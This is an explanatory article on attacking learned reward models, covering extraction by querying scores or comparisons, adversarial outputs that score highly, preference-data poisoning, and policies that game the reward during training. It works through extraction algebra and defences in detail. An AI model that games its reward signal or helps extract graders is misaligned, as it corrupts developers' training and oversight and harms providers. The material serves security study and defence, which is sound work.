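# Extracting and exploiting learned reward models

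## What is a learned reward model, and who might attack it?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher when people are more likely to prefer that response. Developers of language models use reward models when they cannot write down a formula for what they want, such as a faithful summary or a helpful answer. People can usually pick the better of two answers, and a network can learn to predict their choices. Developers then use its scores in place of human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known use of reward models, a developer adjusts a language model so that its responses score higher. Developers also use the scores to select training data and to screen the outputs of finished systems, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues note in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025).

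This raises two security questions. The first is how much of a reward model an outsider can reconstruct from its scores, its comparisons or the behaviour of a language model trained on it, without access to its weights (the network's numerical parameters). The second is how attackers can find, or ordinary training can produce, bad responses that score highly.

The recipe for these models has changed little. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, building on *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI then used it for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes essentially the same standard recipe.

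### From text to a number

Most reward models begin as language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Its last layer turns these vectors into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, the developer replaces that last layer with a much smaller one, the reward head. The rest of the language model is called the backbone.

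The backbone reads the prompt x and the response y as one sequence. The head takes only the vector at the final token, h, and multiplies it by a column of weights w, one for each entry of h:

r(x, y) = h · w

The result is the score, and the outputs at all other tokens are ignored. Stiennon and colleagues initialized the head randomly and the backbone from a model they had already trained to write summaries.

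The head is much smaller than the backbone. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, h has 2,048 entries, so a linear head needs about two thousand weights, while the backbone has roughly a billion. *OR Else* (2026) describes a reward model that uses this backbone with a larger head of about a million parameters, and training changed only the head. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a linear layer on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has 72 billion parameters. If the backbone is a public model and the developer left it unchanged, someone who wants to copy the reward model only has to find the head.

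### Training on comparisons

Each training example is a pair of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A language model with suitable instructions now often supplies the labels instead of people.

To get from scores to choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

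P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeler actually made:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeler had chosen the other response, the model would have given that choice a probability of only 0.27, and the loss would have been 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a lead of 3 for the preferred response gives 0.05. Training adjusts the weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the observed choice, which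 is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change the weights.

Scores of 102 and 101 would have given the same loss. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, each prompt could have its own zero. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the loss and this invariance in full. Developers fix the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A score of 2 doesn't show on its own whether a response is good, and neither does a high score reported for an attack.

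### How the score is used

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy, which is the model that writes the responses, generates n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change any model's weights. Only the ranking matters, so a copy of the reward model that ranks the n responses in the same order picks the same response even if its scores are quite different.

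Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Left at that, the policy could drift anywhere. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the reference policy, the version from before reward training. The usual objective is to maximise

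E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy in training, π_ref is the reference policy, and E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The number β sets the price per nat. For a single response the same objective reads

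r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

If the trained policy is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to produce a response, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.0. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, so a score of 2 counts as 1.7.

Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. InstructGPT's developers added it to limit overoptimisation, in which further training raises the score while the real quality stalls or falls. Unlike best-of-n, this objective depends on the scale of the reward, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change which policy is best, even if the constant differs between prompts.

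Best-of-n also shifts the distribution of responses. If a share u of the policy's responses score below a given response, best-of-n makes that response n · u^(n−1) times as likely. The average logarithm of this ratio, which measures the size of the shift, is log n − (n − 1)/n if no two responses tie. This is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64, so even a large n stays fairly close to the reference policy.

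The method works. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on reward scores to the reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Some learned sources of reward take other forms. A process reward model, typically used in mathematics, scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. It learns from annotations that mark each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. A model judge is a language model instructed to compare or grade responses, and it gives its verdict in words. Lambert traces the rise of model judges to the cost of human preference data. The drawback, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), is that a policy trained on a judge's verdicts optimises one model's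 approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

### What counts as fooling a reward model

Any claim that a response scores too highly needs a second measure to compare with. The score that training optimises is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands in for is the gold reward. Bukharin and colleagues, whose Adv-RM method trains one language model to attack reward models, count an attack as successful when it produces two responses y1 and y2 to the same prompt such that

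R(x, y1) > R(x, y2) while G(x, y1) < G(x, y2)

with R for the target reward model and G for the gold reward. The target puts y1 first and the gold reward puts y2 first; y1 is the adversarial output. The criterion compares two responses because, as above, a lone score has no fixed meaning.

Taken literally, this condition is weak. If a reward model disagrees with the gold reward on a quarter of randomly chosen pairs, those pairs satisfy the condition without any attack. Two very similar responses can also satisfy it by chance. Bukharin and colleagues therefore add a stricter test where they can compute the gold reward. Under this test, y1 must score above the average ordinary response on the target and more than 1.96 standard deviations below it on the gold reward. This is closer to what people usually have in mind, which is a plainly bad response with a good score.

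G is hard to measure because nobody observes what developers truly want as a number. Human judgement is the nearest thing, and it is noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who had produced none of the training data agreed on 77.3%. When the researchers on the summary project judged summaries themselves, they agreed with one another 73% of the time. If careful people disagree on about a quarter of pairs, one labeler's disagreement with the reward model on one pair proves very little. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also points out that it is circular to have the labelers who supplied the training comparisons judge the trained policy, because this shows only that the policy has satisfied those labelers, perhaps by appealing to their quirks. In that project, the labelers rated some summaries highly that the researchers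 thought were fairly poor.

Experimenters often use a model in place of the human. Bukharin and colleagues used a synthetic set-up from earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model relabels a preference dataset and smaller proxy reward models train on its labels. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 8 billion. The experimenter can look up the gold score of any response, which is convenient and makes clean curves possible, but the gold model is still only another reward model. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked real systems, the same 70-billion-parameter model was one of the targets, and it also gave high scores to nonsense. For those attacks they needed outside judges. They used four human annotators, who compared 50 samples per method, and two model judges, which they warn adversarial text may also fool.

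### Who might attack, and with what access

What an outsider can do depends first on what comes back when they ask.

| Access | What the outsider obtains | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Scores and internal vectors for any text, and the direction in which a small change would raise the score | The developer; anyone, if the model is public |
| Scores | One number for each prompt and response submitted | A customer of a grading service |
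| Comparisons only | Which of two responses ranks higher, without the margin | A customer of a service that only ranks |
| Trained policy only | Responses that the reward has shaped, sometimes with their probabilities | Any user of a deployed chatbot |

Each row differs greatly from the next in how much an attacker can learn. Scores of 2 and 1 reveal the gap between them, and therefore the 0.73 from the example above, while a comparison alone reveals only the winner. Each query also costs outsiders money or risks detection. Research on copying language models already takes the number of queries into account. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), for example, compares six attacks under the same query budget.

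A competitor who copies a grader wants a surrogate reward model that ranks responses as the original does, without paying to collect preferences. Collecting them is expensive, and InstructGPT required about 40 contractors and comparisons on some 33,000 prompts. The competitor has no particular interest in the grader's mistakes, but the surrogate will probably reproduce some of them.

An auditor is less interested in copying a reward model than in learning what it rewards, such as flattery or long answers. Often the auditor can examine only the trained policy. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward generally cannot be identified robustly from demonstrations of behaviour. They are writing about human demonstrators, but an auditor watching a chatbot has to make the same kind of inference.

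A red team attacks a system to find its faults before others do. It wants adversarial outputs, and if it uses a surrogate at all, it does so only to practise finding them. A malicious outsider who wants bad text to pass a filter would look for the same outputs but keep them secret.

An attacker can also act before the reward model exists, by corrupting the preference data. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped preference labels and, in the most extreme case, reached their goal every time by altering only 0.3% of the data. Success varied widely between domains. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that an attacker who adds false comparisons, instead of flipping existing ones, may need a great many.

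The last possible attacker is the policy being trained, which can exploit the reward model without aiming to. Ordinary training scores the policy's own responses and makes high-scoring ones more probable, including those that score well because of the reward model's errors. Wang and colleagues describe policies that come to treat the evaluator as a target to game. Some policies may do this, but the update rule is enough to produce exploitation without it. The policy's search is also much more limited than a red team's. The policy starts from the reference policy, is penalized for each nat of divergence from it, and improves only on responses that it already produces occasionally. A deliberate attack that nearly always succeeds therefore shows that the errors exist and can be found, but separate evidence is needed to show how often ordinary training encounters them.

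## Can a reward model be copied by querying it?

Suppose an outsider can send a reward model as many prompts and responses as they like. Some of the model may still stay hidden, because two different reward models can give identical answers to every question of a given kind. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe this limit by sorting reward functions into groups. For a source of data f, two reward functions R1 and R2 belong to the same group if

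f(R1) = f(R2)

If a source would produce the same data under two reward models, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. An outsider can at most identify the group of reward models that would all produce that data.

### What each kind of answer fixes

The theorems of Skalse and colleagues cover tasks with many steps. A single response to a prompt is the one-step case, where the groups are easy to work out.

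Querying a reward model reveals its scores only for the responses an outsider submits. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 tokens, so almost all of them will never be queried. A copy's scores for the rest depend on the assumptions used to build it.

An outsider learns less from choice probabilities than from the scores themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if one response is preferred to another with probability p, the gap between their scores is log(p / (1 − p)). The outsider can therefore recover every score gap between responses to the same prompt, but this determines the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt.

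If the service reports which of two responses to a prompt scored higher, and does so without noise, the comparisons determine only the order of the scores for each prompt. Any transformation of the scores that keeps this order, even a different one for each prompt, leaves all the answers unchanged.

A noisy judge reveals more about its scores than a perfectly consistent one. A Bradley-Terry judge asked 1,000 times to compare two responses that score 2 and 1 will pick the lower-scoring one about 270 times, and that rate reveals the size of the gap. A consistent judge would pick the higher-scoring one every time, which shows only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that recovering the gap this way depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data, and real judges are unlikely to match the formula perfectly.

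Whether the leftover ambiguity matters depends on how the outsider wants to use the copy. It is harmless if every reward function in the group gives the same result for that use.

| What the service returns | What it fixes | Uses for which that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | The reward at the queried points | Any use confined to those points |
| Choice probabilities | Score gaps within each prompt | Best-of-n; reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
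| Noiseless comparisons | The order within each prompt | Best-of-n; checking whether one response outranks another |

Matching the target's ranking of responses isn't enough for reinforcement learning, because training maximizes average reward. Say three responses score 0, 1 and 3 on the target and 0, 2 and 3 on the copy, so the ranking is the same. A policy that writes the worst and the best response equally often averages 1.5 on both models. A policy that always writes the middle response averages 1 on the target and 2 on the copy, so it is the worse policy on the target but the better one on the copy. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their own setting, where most sources of data are enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment but noiseless comparisons are not.

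### Solving for the reward head

An outsider who knows the form of the reward model can do much better than one who has to guess it. Take a linear reward head on top of a public backbone that the developer left unchanged. The outsider can run the backbone at home and compute the vector h for any text. The only unknowns are the d weights of the head, where d is the width of h, and an offset b that many implementations add:

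r = w · h + b

Each query supplies one linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns. With d = 2, suppose three responses have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the service scores them 3, 1 and 3.5. Then

w1 + b = 3
w2 + b = 1
w1 + w2 + b = 3.5

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives w2 = 0.5. Subtracting the second from the last gives w1 = 2.5, so b = 0.5. The outsider can now score any other response without querying the reward model. For example, a response with the vector (2, 1) gets 2 × 2.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6.

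The queries have to be independent. If the third vector had been (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the other two, its score would have been 2 whatever the weights were, and the outsider would have learned nothing. At a width of 4,096, recovering the head takes 4,097 independent queries. If the service returns choice probabilities instead of scores, the offset cancels and 4,096 independent pairs determine the weights.

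Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, show that knowing the vectors is enough. The outsider doesn't have to choose them, which would be hard because it isn't easy to write a text that produces a given h. Vectors drawn at random are independent with probability 1. But because computers round numbers, solving exactly d + 1 equations can give unstable answers, so the researchers collect more equations and take the least-squares solution, the one with the smallest total squared error.

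Copying a model by querying it predates language-model services. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial prediction services that returned a confidence value with each predicted class. For logistic regression, that value is σ(w · x + b), where x is the customer's input. Applying the inverse of σ gives a linear equation in w and b. *Attacking Machine Learning models as part of a cyber kill chain* (2017) reports that the attack recovered such models exactly with 41 queries on average. A Bradley-Terry probability is the same function applied to the difference between two vectors, so the same algebra applies.

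A better-known attack on commercial language models works less well on reward models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, without knowing anything about the rest of the network. A language model's final layer turns a vector of width h into one number for each token in the vocabulary, often 100,000 or so, so these lists of numbers all lie in a space of only h dimensions. After somewhat more than h queries, new lists are combinations of old ones, and the point at which this happens reveals the width. The same calculation then yields the layer's weights, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix. This is another case where queries cannot distinguish between a group of possible models, since the rest of the network could absorb the inverse of that matrix without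 changing any output. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, they confirmed the width and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost between $2,000 and $8,000 in queries, depending on the version.

A reward model returns one number per query, while a language model can return thousands. Carlini and colleagues note that their attack works only because the language model's output is wider than its hidden vector. A reward model's output never is, so an outsider attacking one still has to know its backbone. Carlini and colleagues also see no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer.

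### When the developer has trained the backbone

Usually the developer trains the backbone together with the head. The service then multiplies its head weights by vectors from the modified backbone, but the outsider can only compute vectors from the public one, so the outsider's equations are wrong. More queries don't fix this, because least squares converges on the head that best approximates the target's scores from the public backbone's vectors, and that approximation may be poor.

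Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues measured how often a copied classifier gives the same label as its target. Their targets were text classifiers built on versions of BERT, an early public language model, with widths of 768 and 512. One task (SST-2) was to label sentences as positive or negative, and the other (MNLI) was to choose which of three labels describes how two sentences relate. They trained some classifiers with the backbone frozen and others with it free to change. To make each copy, they extracted the target's head and attached it to the public backbone.

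| Target | Accuracy, frozen | Copy agrees, frozen | Accuracy, trained backbone | Copy agrees, trained backbone | Queries, trained backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, width 768 | 75% | 100% | 91% | 83% | 1,821 |
| SST-2, width 512 | 70% | 100% | 87% | 79% | 1,821 |
| MNLI, width 768 | 43% | 100% | 83% | 44% | 3,456 |
| MNLI, width 512 | 45% | 100% | 77% | 44% | 3,584 |

The attack worked perfectly when the backbone was frozen. It needed 769 and 513 queries for SST-2, in each case one more than the width, and about twice the width for MNLI. When the backbone was trained, agreement fell to about 80% on SST-2 (chance is 50%) and 44% on MNLI (chance is 33%). Agreement dropped gradually as the researchers raised the backbone's learning rate.

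The classifiers that were easy to copy were also inaccurate, and on MNLI those with frozen backbones did little better than guessing. A developer who wanted a good model would have trained the backbone anyway, which would have made this attack much harder. It is less clear whether this holds for today's reward models, since a much larger modern backbone may support a decent head without further training.

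The outsider can also train a backbone, usually by sending many texts to the service, recording the probabilities it returns and training their own copy of the public network to reproduce them. For the larger BERT model on MNLI, this gave 38% agreement with the target after 1,536 queries and 75% after 39,270. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues then solved for the head again, using the new backbone's vectors and the answers they already had. At the larger query counts, this hybrid matched or beat plain training on accuracy in 17 of 18 combinations of model and task, though by at most about 3 percentage points. At small query counts it was usually worse, probably because the copied backbone was still too different from the target's.

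All of these targets were classifiers. A copied classifier only has to put each text on the right side of a boundary, while a copied reward model has to rank responses that may all be quite good, so we can infer little from 83% agreement on sentiment labels about how well a copied reward model would rank. The algebra for a frozen backbone is the same in both cases, so it should carry over, but the figures for a trained backbone are at best weak evidence about reward models.

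### Learning from comparisons alone

If the service only reports which response scored higher, each answer gives the outsider an inequality instead of an equation. In the two-weight example, the true weights are 2.5 and 0.5, so their ratio is 5. Comparing a response with vector (1, 0) to one with vector (0, 1) shows that w1 is larger than w2. Comparing (1, 0) to (0, 4) shows that w1 is more than four times w2, and comparing it to (0, 6) shows that w1 is less than six times w2. Further comparisons can narrow this range to any precision, but they can't reveal the scale of the weights, since weights of 25 and 5 would produce the same answers, or the offset, which cancels out when two scores are compared.

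Copying a reward model from comparisons takes more queries than copying it from scores. A comparison yields at most one bit, so an outsider who wants roughly 4,096 weights to ten bits each needs at least about 41,000 comparisons, ten times the number of scores that would determine the weights exactly. Attacks on other models show a broadly similar pattern. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that the label-only attacks of Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving. Carlini and colleagues needed 0.25 queries for each output value when the service returned the probabilities of its top five tokens, and 3.7 when it returned only the top token. Their method without probabilities also relied on a feature that let customers add a chosen amount to any token's value, so they could raise a token until it just became the top one. A service that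 ranks responses normally has no such feature, so the outsider has to find responses that happen to score close together.

The third comparison in the example was useful because the outsider could not have predicted the result. Picking questions this way is called active learning, and *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) cites work showing that model extraction closely resembles it. For a reward model, the natural choice is a pair of responses that the current surrogate scores almost equally. Pairs with very different scores mostly confirm what the surrogate already predicts. But the surrogate could still rank some of those pairs wrongly, so an outsider who never checks any of them may miss large mistakes.

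If the backbone was also trained, the inequalities no longer refer to known vectors, and the outsider has to train a complete surrogate. The procedure is ordinary reward modelling with the target in place of the labelers. Because the target's rankings are always consistent, a surrogate that already ranks every pair correctly can still lower its loss by doubling all its scores. The size of its score gaps then depends much more on how long the outsider trained it and with what settings than on the target. Such a surrogate could work well for best-of-n but give misleading rewards in reinforcement learning.

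In the closest experiment, reported in *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) attacked neural networks that rank passages by relevance to a search query. They assumed that the attacker sees the ranked list but no scores, and might obtain a small part of the original training data. They took pairs of passages from the top of each list and trained a surrogate model to predict which one the target model had ranked higher for that query. On a standard test of how high the first relevant passage ranks, the surrogate scored 89.9 and the target 90.1. The two models' top-ten lists overlapped by 77.2%.

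This supports the idea that an attacker can make a useful copy of a network from ranking order alone, without seeing its internals. But judging relevance to a query is a narrower task than judging a chatbot's answer, and a reward model also has to score many kinds of text that never appear in search results.

### Trying every one-word answer

If responses are very short, an outsider can query every possible one without making any assumptions about the reward model. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. They had the weights, but an outsider with access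 to scores could do the same by paying for the queries. An outsider who could only get comparisons between responses would need about two million comparisons to rank all 128,000 tokens.

The result is an exact description of a tiny part of the reward model, which would be useful to an auditor. Two models from the same developer differed considerably. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and the other to "freedom" and "opportunity". The first gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, even though the question was about the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur mainly in the rejected responses of the training data.

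The researchers also asked for the worst thing ever. Tokens that scored high on this question often scored low on the positive one, but a few scored high on both, including non-committal answers such as "depends". Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive a word is, that effect remained statistically significant in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and in eight for the "worst". They take this as a sign that tendencies of the underlying language model carry over into the reward.

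In a further test, the ten reward models ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts that visitors to a website had already compared. The average Kendall correlation between two models was 0.55. This is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ties aside, two models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way on average. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Nine of the ten were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, so a surrogate that does as well as its target on a benchmark may still rank many things differently.

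The approach is practical only for very short responses, because a 128,000-token vocabulary already allows 16 billion two-token answers. For longer ones, Christian and colleagues switched to a gradient-guided search, which requires the reward model's weights or a good surrogate.

### Copying the scores and copying the mistakes

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between two aims of an extraction attack. One is accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the target on some kind of input. The other is fidelity, where the copy gives the same output as the target on every input, including when the target is wrong. Accuracy is enough for a competitor who wants a cheap grader, but someone who wants to fool the target needs fidelity, at least around the target's mistakes, because an adversarial output found on the copy works on the target only if the target makes the same mistake.

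High agreement on ordinary text doesn't guarantee that a surrogate copies the target's mistakes. Suppose a reward model is wrong about 25 of 100 ordinary pairs and a surrogate agrees with it on 90. If all ten disagreements fall among the target's mistakes, the surrogate reproduces only 15 of the 25. In *Order-Disorder*, the surrogate was almost exactly as good as the target at finding relevant passages, but more than a fifth of its top-ten choices were different.

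A copy can agree with its target even less on unusual text, which is where an attacker tends to look. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues built copies of their classifiers from two sets of queries, one of normal sentences and one of random strings, and tested each copy on both. For the larger MNLI model with a trained backbone, each copy agreed with the target more often on the kind of text used to build it. The copy built from normal sentences agreed on 41% of normal inputs and 21% of random ones, while the copy built from random strings agreed on 36% of normal inputs and 74% of random ones. These were weak copies of classifiers, but the pattern is likely to hold for reward models too. An attacker who wants the surrogate to share the target's errors should probably query the target with unusual text, test on the target whatever fools the surrogate, and add the target's answers to the surrogate's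 training data.

Starting the copy from the same public backbone as the target may also help, because the two models may share some mistakes before any query. Christian and colleagues found that a common base model made two reward models' rankings slightly more alike, although similar standing on RewardBench explained far more of the similarity. In experiments with models that grade their own training data, *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) reports that attacks transferred better when the surrogate came from the same model family as the target.

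Attacks vary widely in how often they transfer. Text that Liu and colleagues optimised on their surrogate raised passages in the target's ranking, but Bukharin and colleagues found no transfer between two reward models from Nvidia's Nemotron series. Some attacks work without a copy. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an attack trained against one model judge also raised the scores other judges gave.

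### The allegation about Claude as a grader

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting the capabilities of its language model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's campaign accounted for over 150,000 of these exchanges. Its targets included grading tasks in which Claude scored responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and so served as a reward model for reinforcement learning.

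This account comes from Anthropic, which says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence using network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. It also says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The post doesn't include the underlying records. In it, Anthropic also argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, which it already supported. The 150,000 figure covers the whole DeepSeek campaign, which also sought reasoning data and politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions. There is no separate count for grading.

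Even if the account is correct, buying or stealing grades differs from reconstructing the grader. A company can train a policy directly on Claude's grades without ever building a copy. It could also train a surrogate on them, but that surrogate would reflect Claude's reading of somebody else's rubric and reveal little about the reward models Anthropic used to train Claude. The case does suggest that a good source of reward is valuable enough for others to take without permission, and that the simplest way to take it is to query the model repeatedly.

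### What a provider can do

The most obvious defence is to give less precise scores. If the service in the earlier example rounded its scores to whole numbers, the outsider would see 3, 1 and 4 instead of 3, 1 and 3.5, and would conclude that the weights are 3 and 1 with no offset, which makes the second weight twice its true value. With many more queries, though, the rounding errors largely average out. Honest customers also lose precision. Scores of 2.4 and 1.6 both round to 2, so someone using best-of-n can no longer tell which response is better. The extreme version of this defence gives only comparisons, and *Order-Disorder* shows that an outsider can learn from those as well.

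Adding random noise involves a similar trade-off. If the provider adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, two responses whose true scores differ by 1 will come out in the wrong order about 8% of the time. An outsider can cut the noise to a tenth by repeating each query 100 times and averaging the scores. The provider can prevent that by always returning the same noisy score for the same text, but the outsider can then query different texts and average out the noise with a least-squares fit. Carlini and colleagues think that enough noise would stop their attack but warn that it could make the model less useful. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expect rounding and noise to work against equation-solving, but they did not test either.

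Rate limits make an attack slower and more expensive. They help most when the attack needs far more queries than a normal customer sends, but copying a linear head on a frozen backbone doesn't need that many. At width 4,096, an attacker can recover the head with 4,097 queries, fewer than a customer sends by running best-of-16 on 257 prompts. For language models, Carlini and colleagues considered limiting how often a customer could query the same prompt in the way their attack required. The provider would have to record every customer's queries. To stop one person from using many accounts, it would also have to pool those records, which creates a privacy risk. OpenAI and Google responded to the attack by restricting the features that made it cheap.

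The remaining option is to look for suspicious traffic. Several detection methods flag customers whose queries differ from normal use. These methods have little to detect if the attacker sends normal text, which also produced better copies for normal use in the classifier experiments. Large campaigns are easier to spot. Anthropic describes prompts that look innocent individually but arrive tens of thousands of times in slight variations across hundreds of coordinated accounts. It has built classifiers to detect such patterns and shares indicators with other companies. Attackers also adapt. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed extraction traffic with ordinary requests, and replaced banned accounts with new ones. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, which also affects genuine users in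 those groups.

A provider can avoid these drawbacks by never offering the reward model as a service. Outsiders can still study the policy trained on it. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) does this by inferring a reward from an aligned model's outputs.

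## Can the reward be recovered from the behaviour of the trained model?

When a developer trains a policy with a KL penalty and training goes well, a known formula relates the policy's final probabilities to the reward. Anyone who has those probabilities and the reference policy's can invert the formula to compute the implicit reward. In practice, an outsider rarely has everything the formula needs, and even a reward that accounts for all of a model's behaviour may not be the one its developer used.

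### Inverting the objective

For one prompt, the developer wants the policy π that maximises E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor, the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives an expression for r, and putting that expression into the objective turns it into

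β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. The expression for r is then the recovery formula:

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when an outsider compares two of them. The formula therefore gives the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt, which is the same information that choice probabilities give.

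Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the first has 0.8 and the second 0.2. The log ratios are log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and log(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, a gap of 1.39. Multiplying this gap by β gives the reward gap, which is 0.14 if β was 0.1 and 0.69 if β was 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would prefer the first answer 53% of the time with the smaller β and 67% with the larger, even though the trained policy is the same in both cases.

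An outsider who doesn't know β therefore can't recover the scale of the reward. The log ratios still rank responses correctly, and training the same reference policy on them with a KL penalty of 1 per nat reproduces the original trained policy. But the outsider needs β to compare the strength of two developers' rewards or to add a recovered reward to another one.

### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. If it had stopped at probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the log-ratio gap would be 0.62, and with β at 0.1 the outsider would infer a reward gap of 0.06 instead of 0.14. If every gap shrank by the same factor, only the scale of the inferred rewards would be wrong, but training is likely to shift the probabilities for some prompts and responses further than others.

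The shortfall is worst for responses that the reference policy almost never writes. For example, a nonsense response might have a reference probability of 10^−40 and a reward 4 points above that of ordinary answers. With β at 0.1, the optimum would make it exp(40), or about 2 × 10^17, times as likely relative to those answers, but it would still be far too rare to appear in training. The policy therefore gets no feedback on the response, whose final probability depends on side effects of other updates. This makes a policy's probabilities a poor way to find the reward model's errors on strange text.

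The outsider also needs the right reference policy. Developers sometimes release a pretrained model alongside the finished chatbot, but the reference policy is often an unreleased version between the two. If the outsider's stand-in gives the first answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the log-ratio gap becomes −0.81, and the reward seems to favour the second answer. Training in several rounds causes a related problem. If two rounds use rewards r1 and r2 with KL penalty coefficients β1 and β2, and the second round starts from the result of the first, comparing the last policy with the first gives r1/β1 + r2/β2 at best. The outsider can't separate the two rewards without the intermediate policy.

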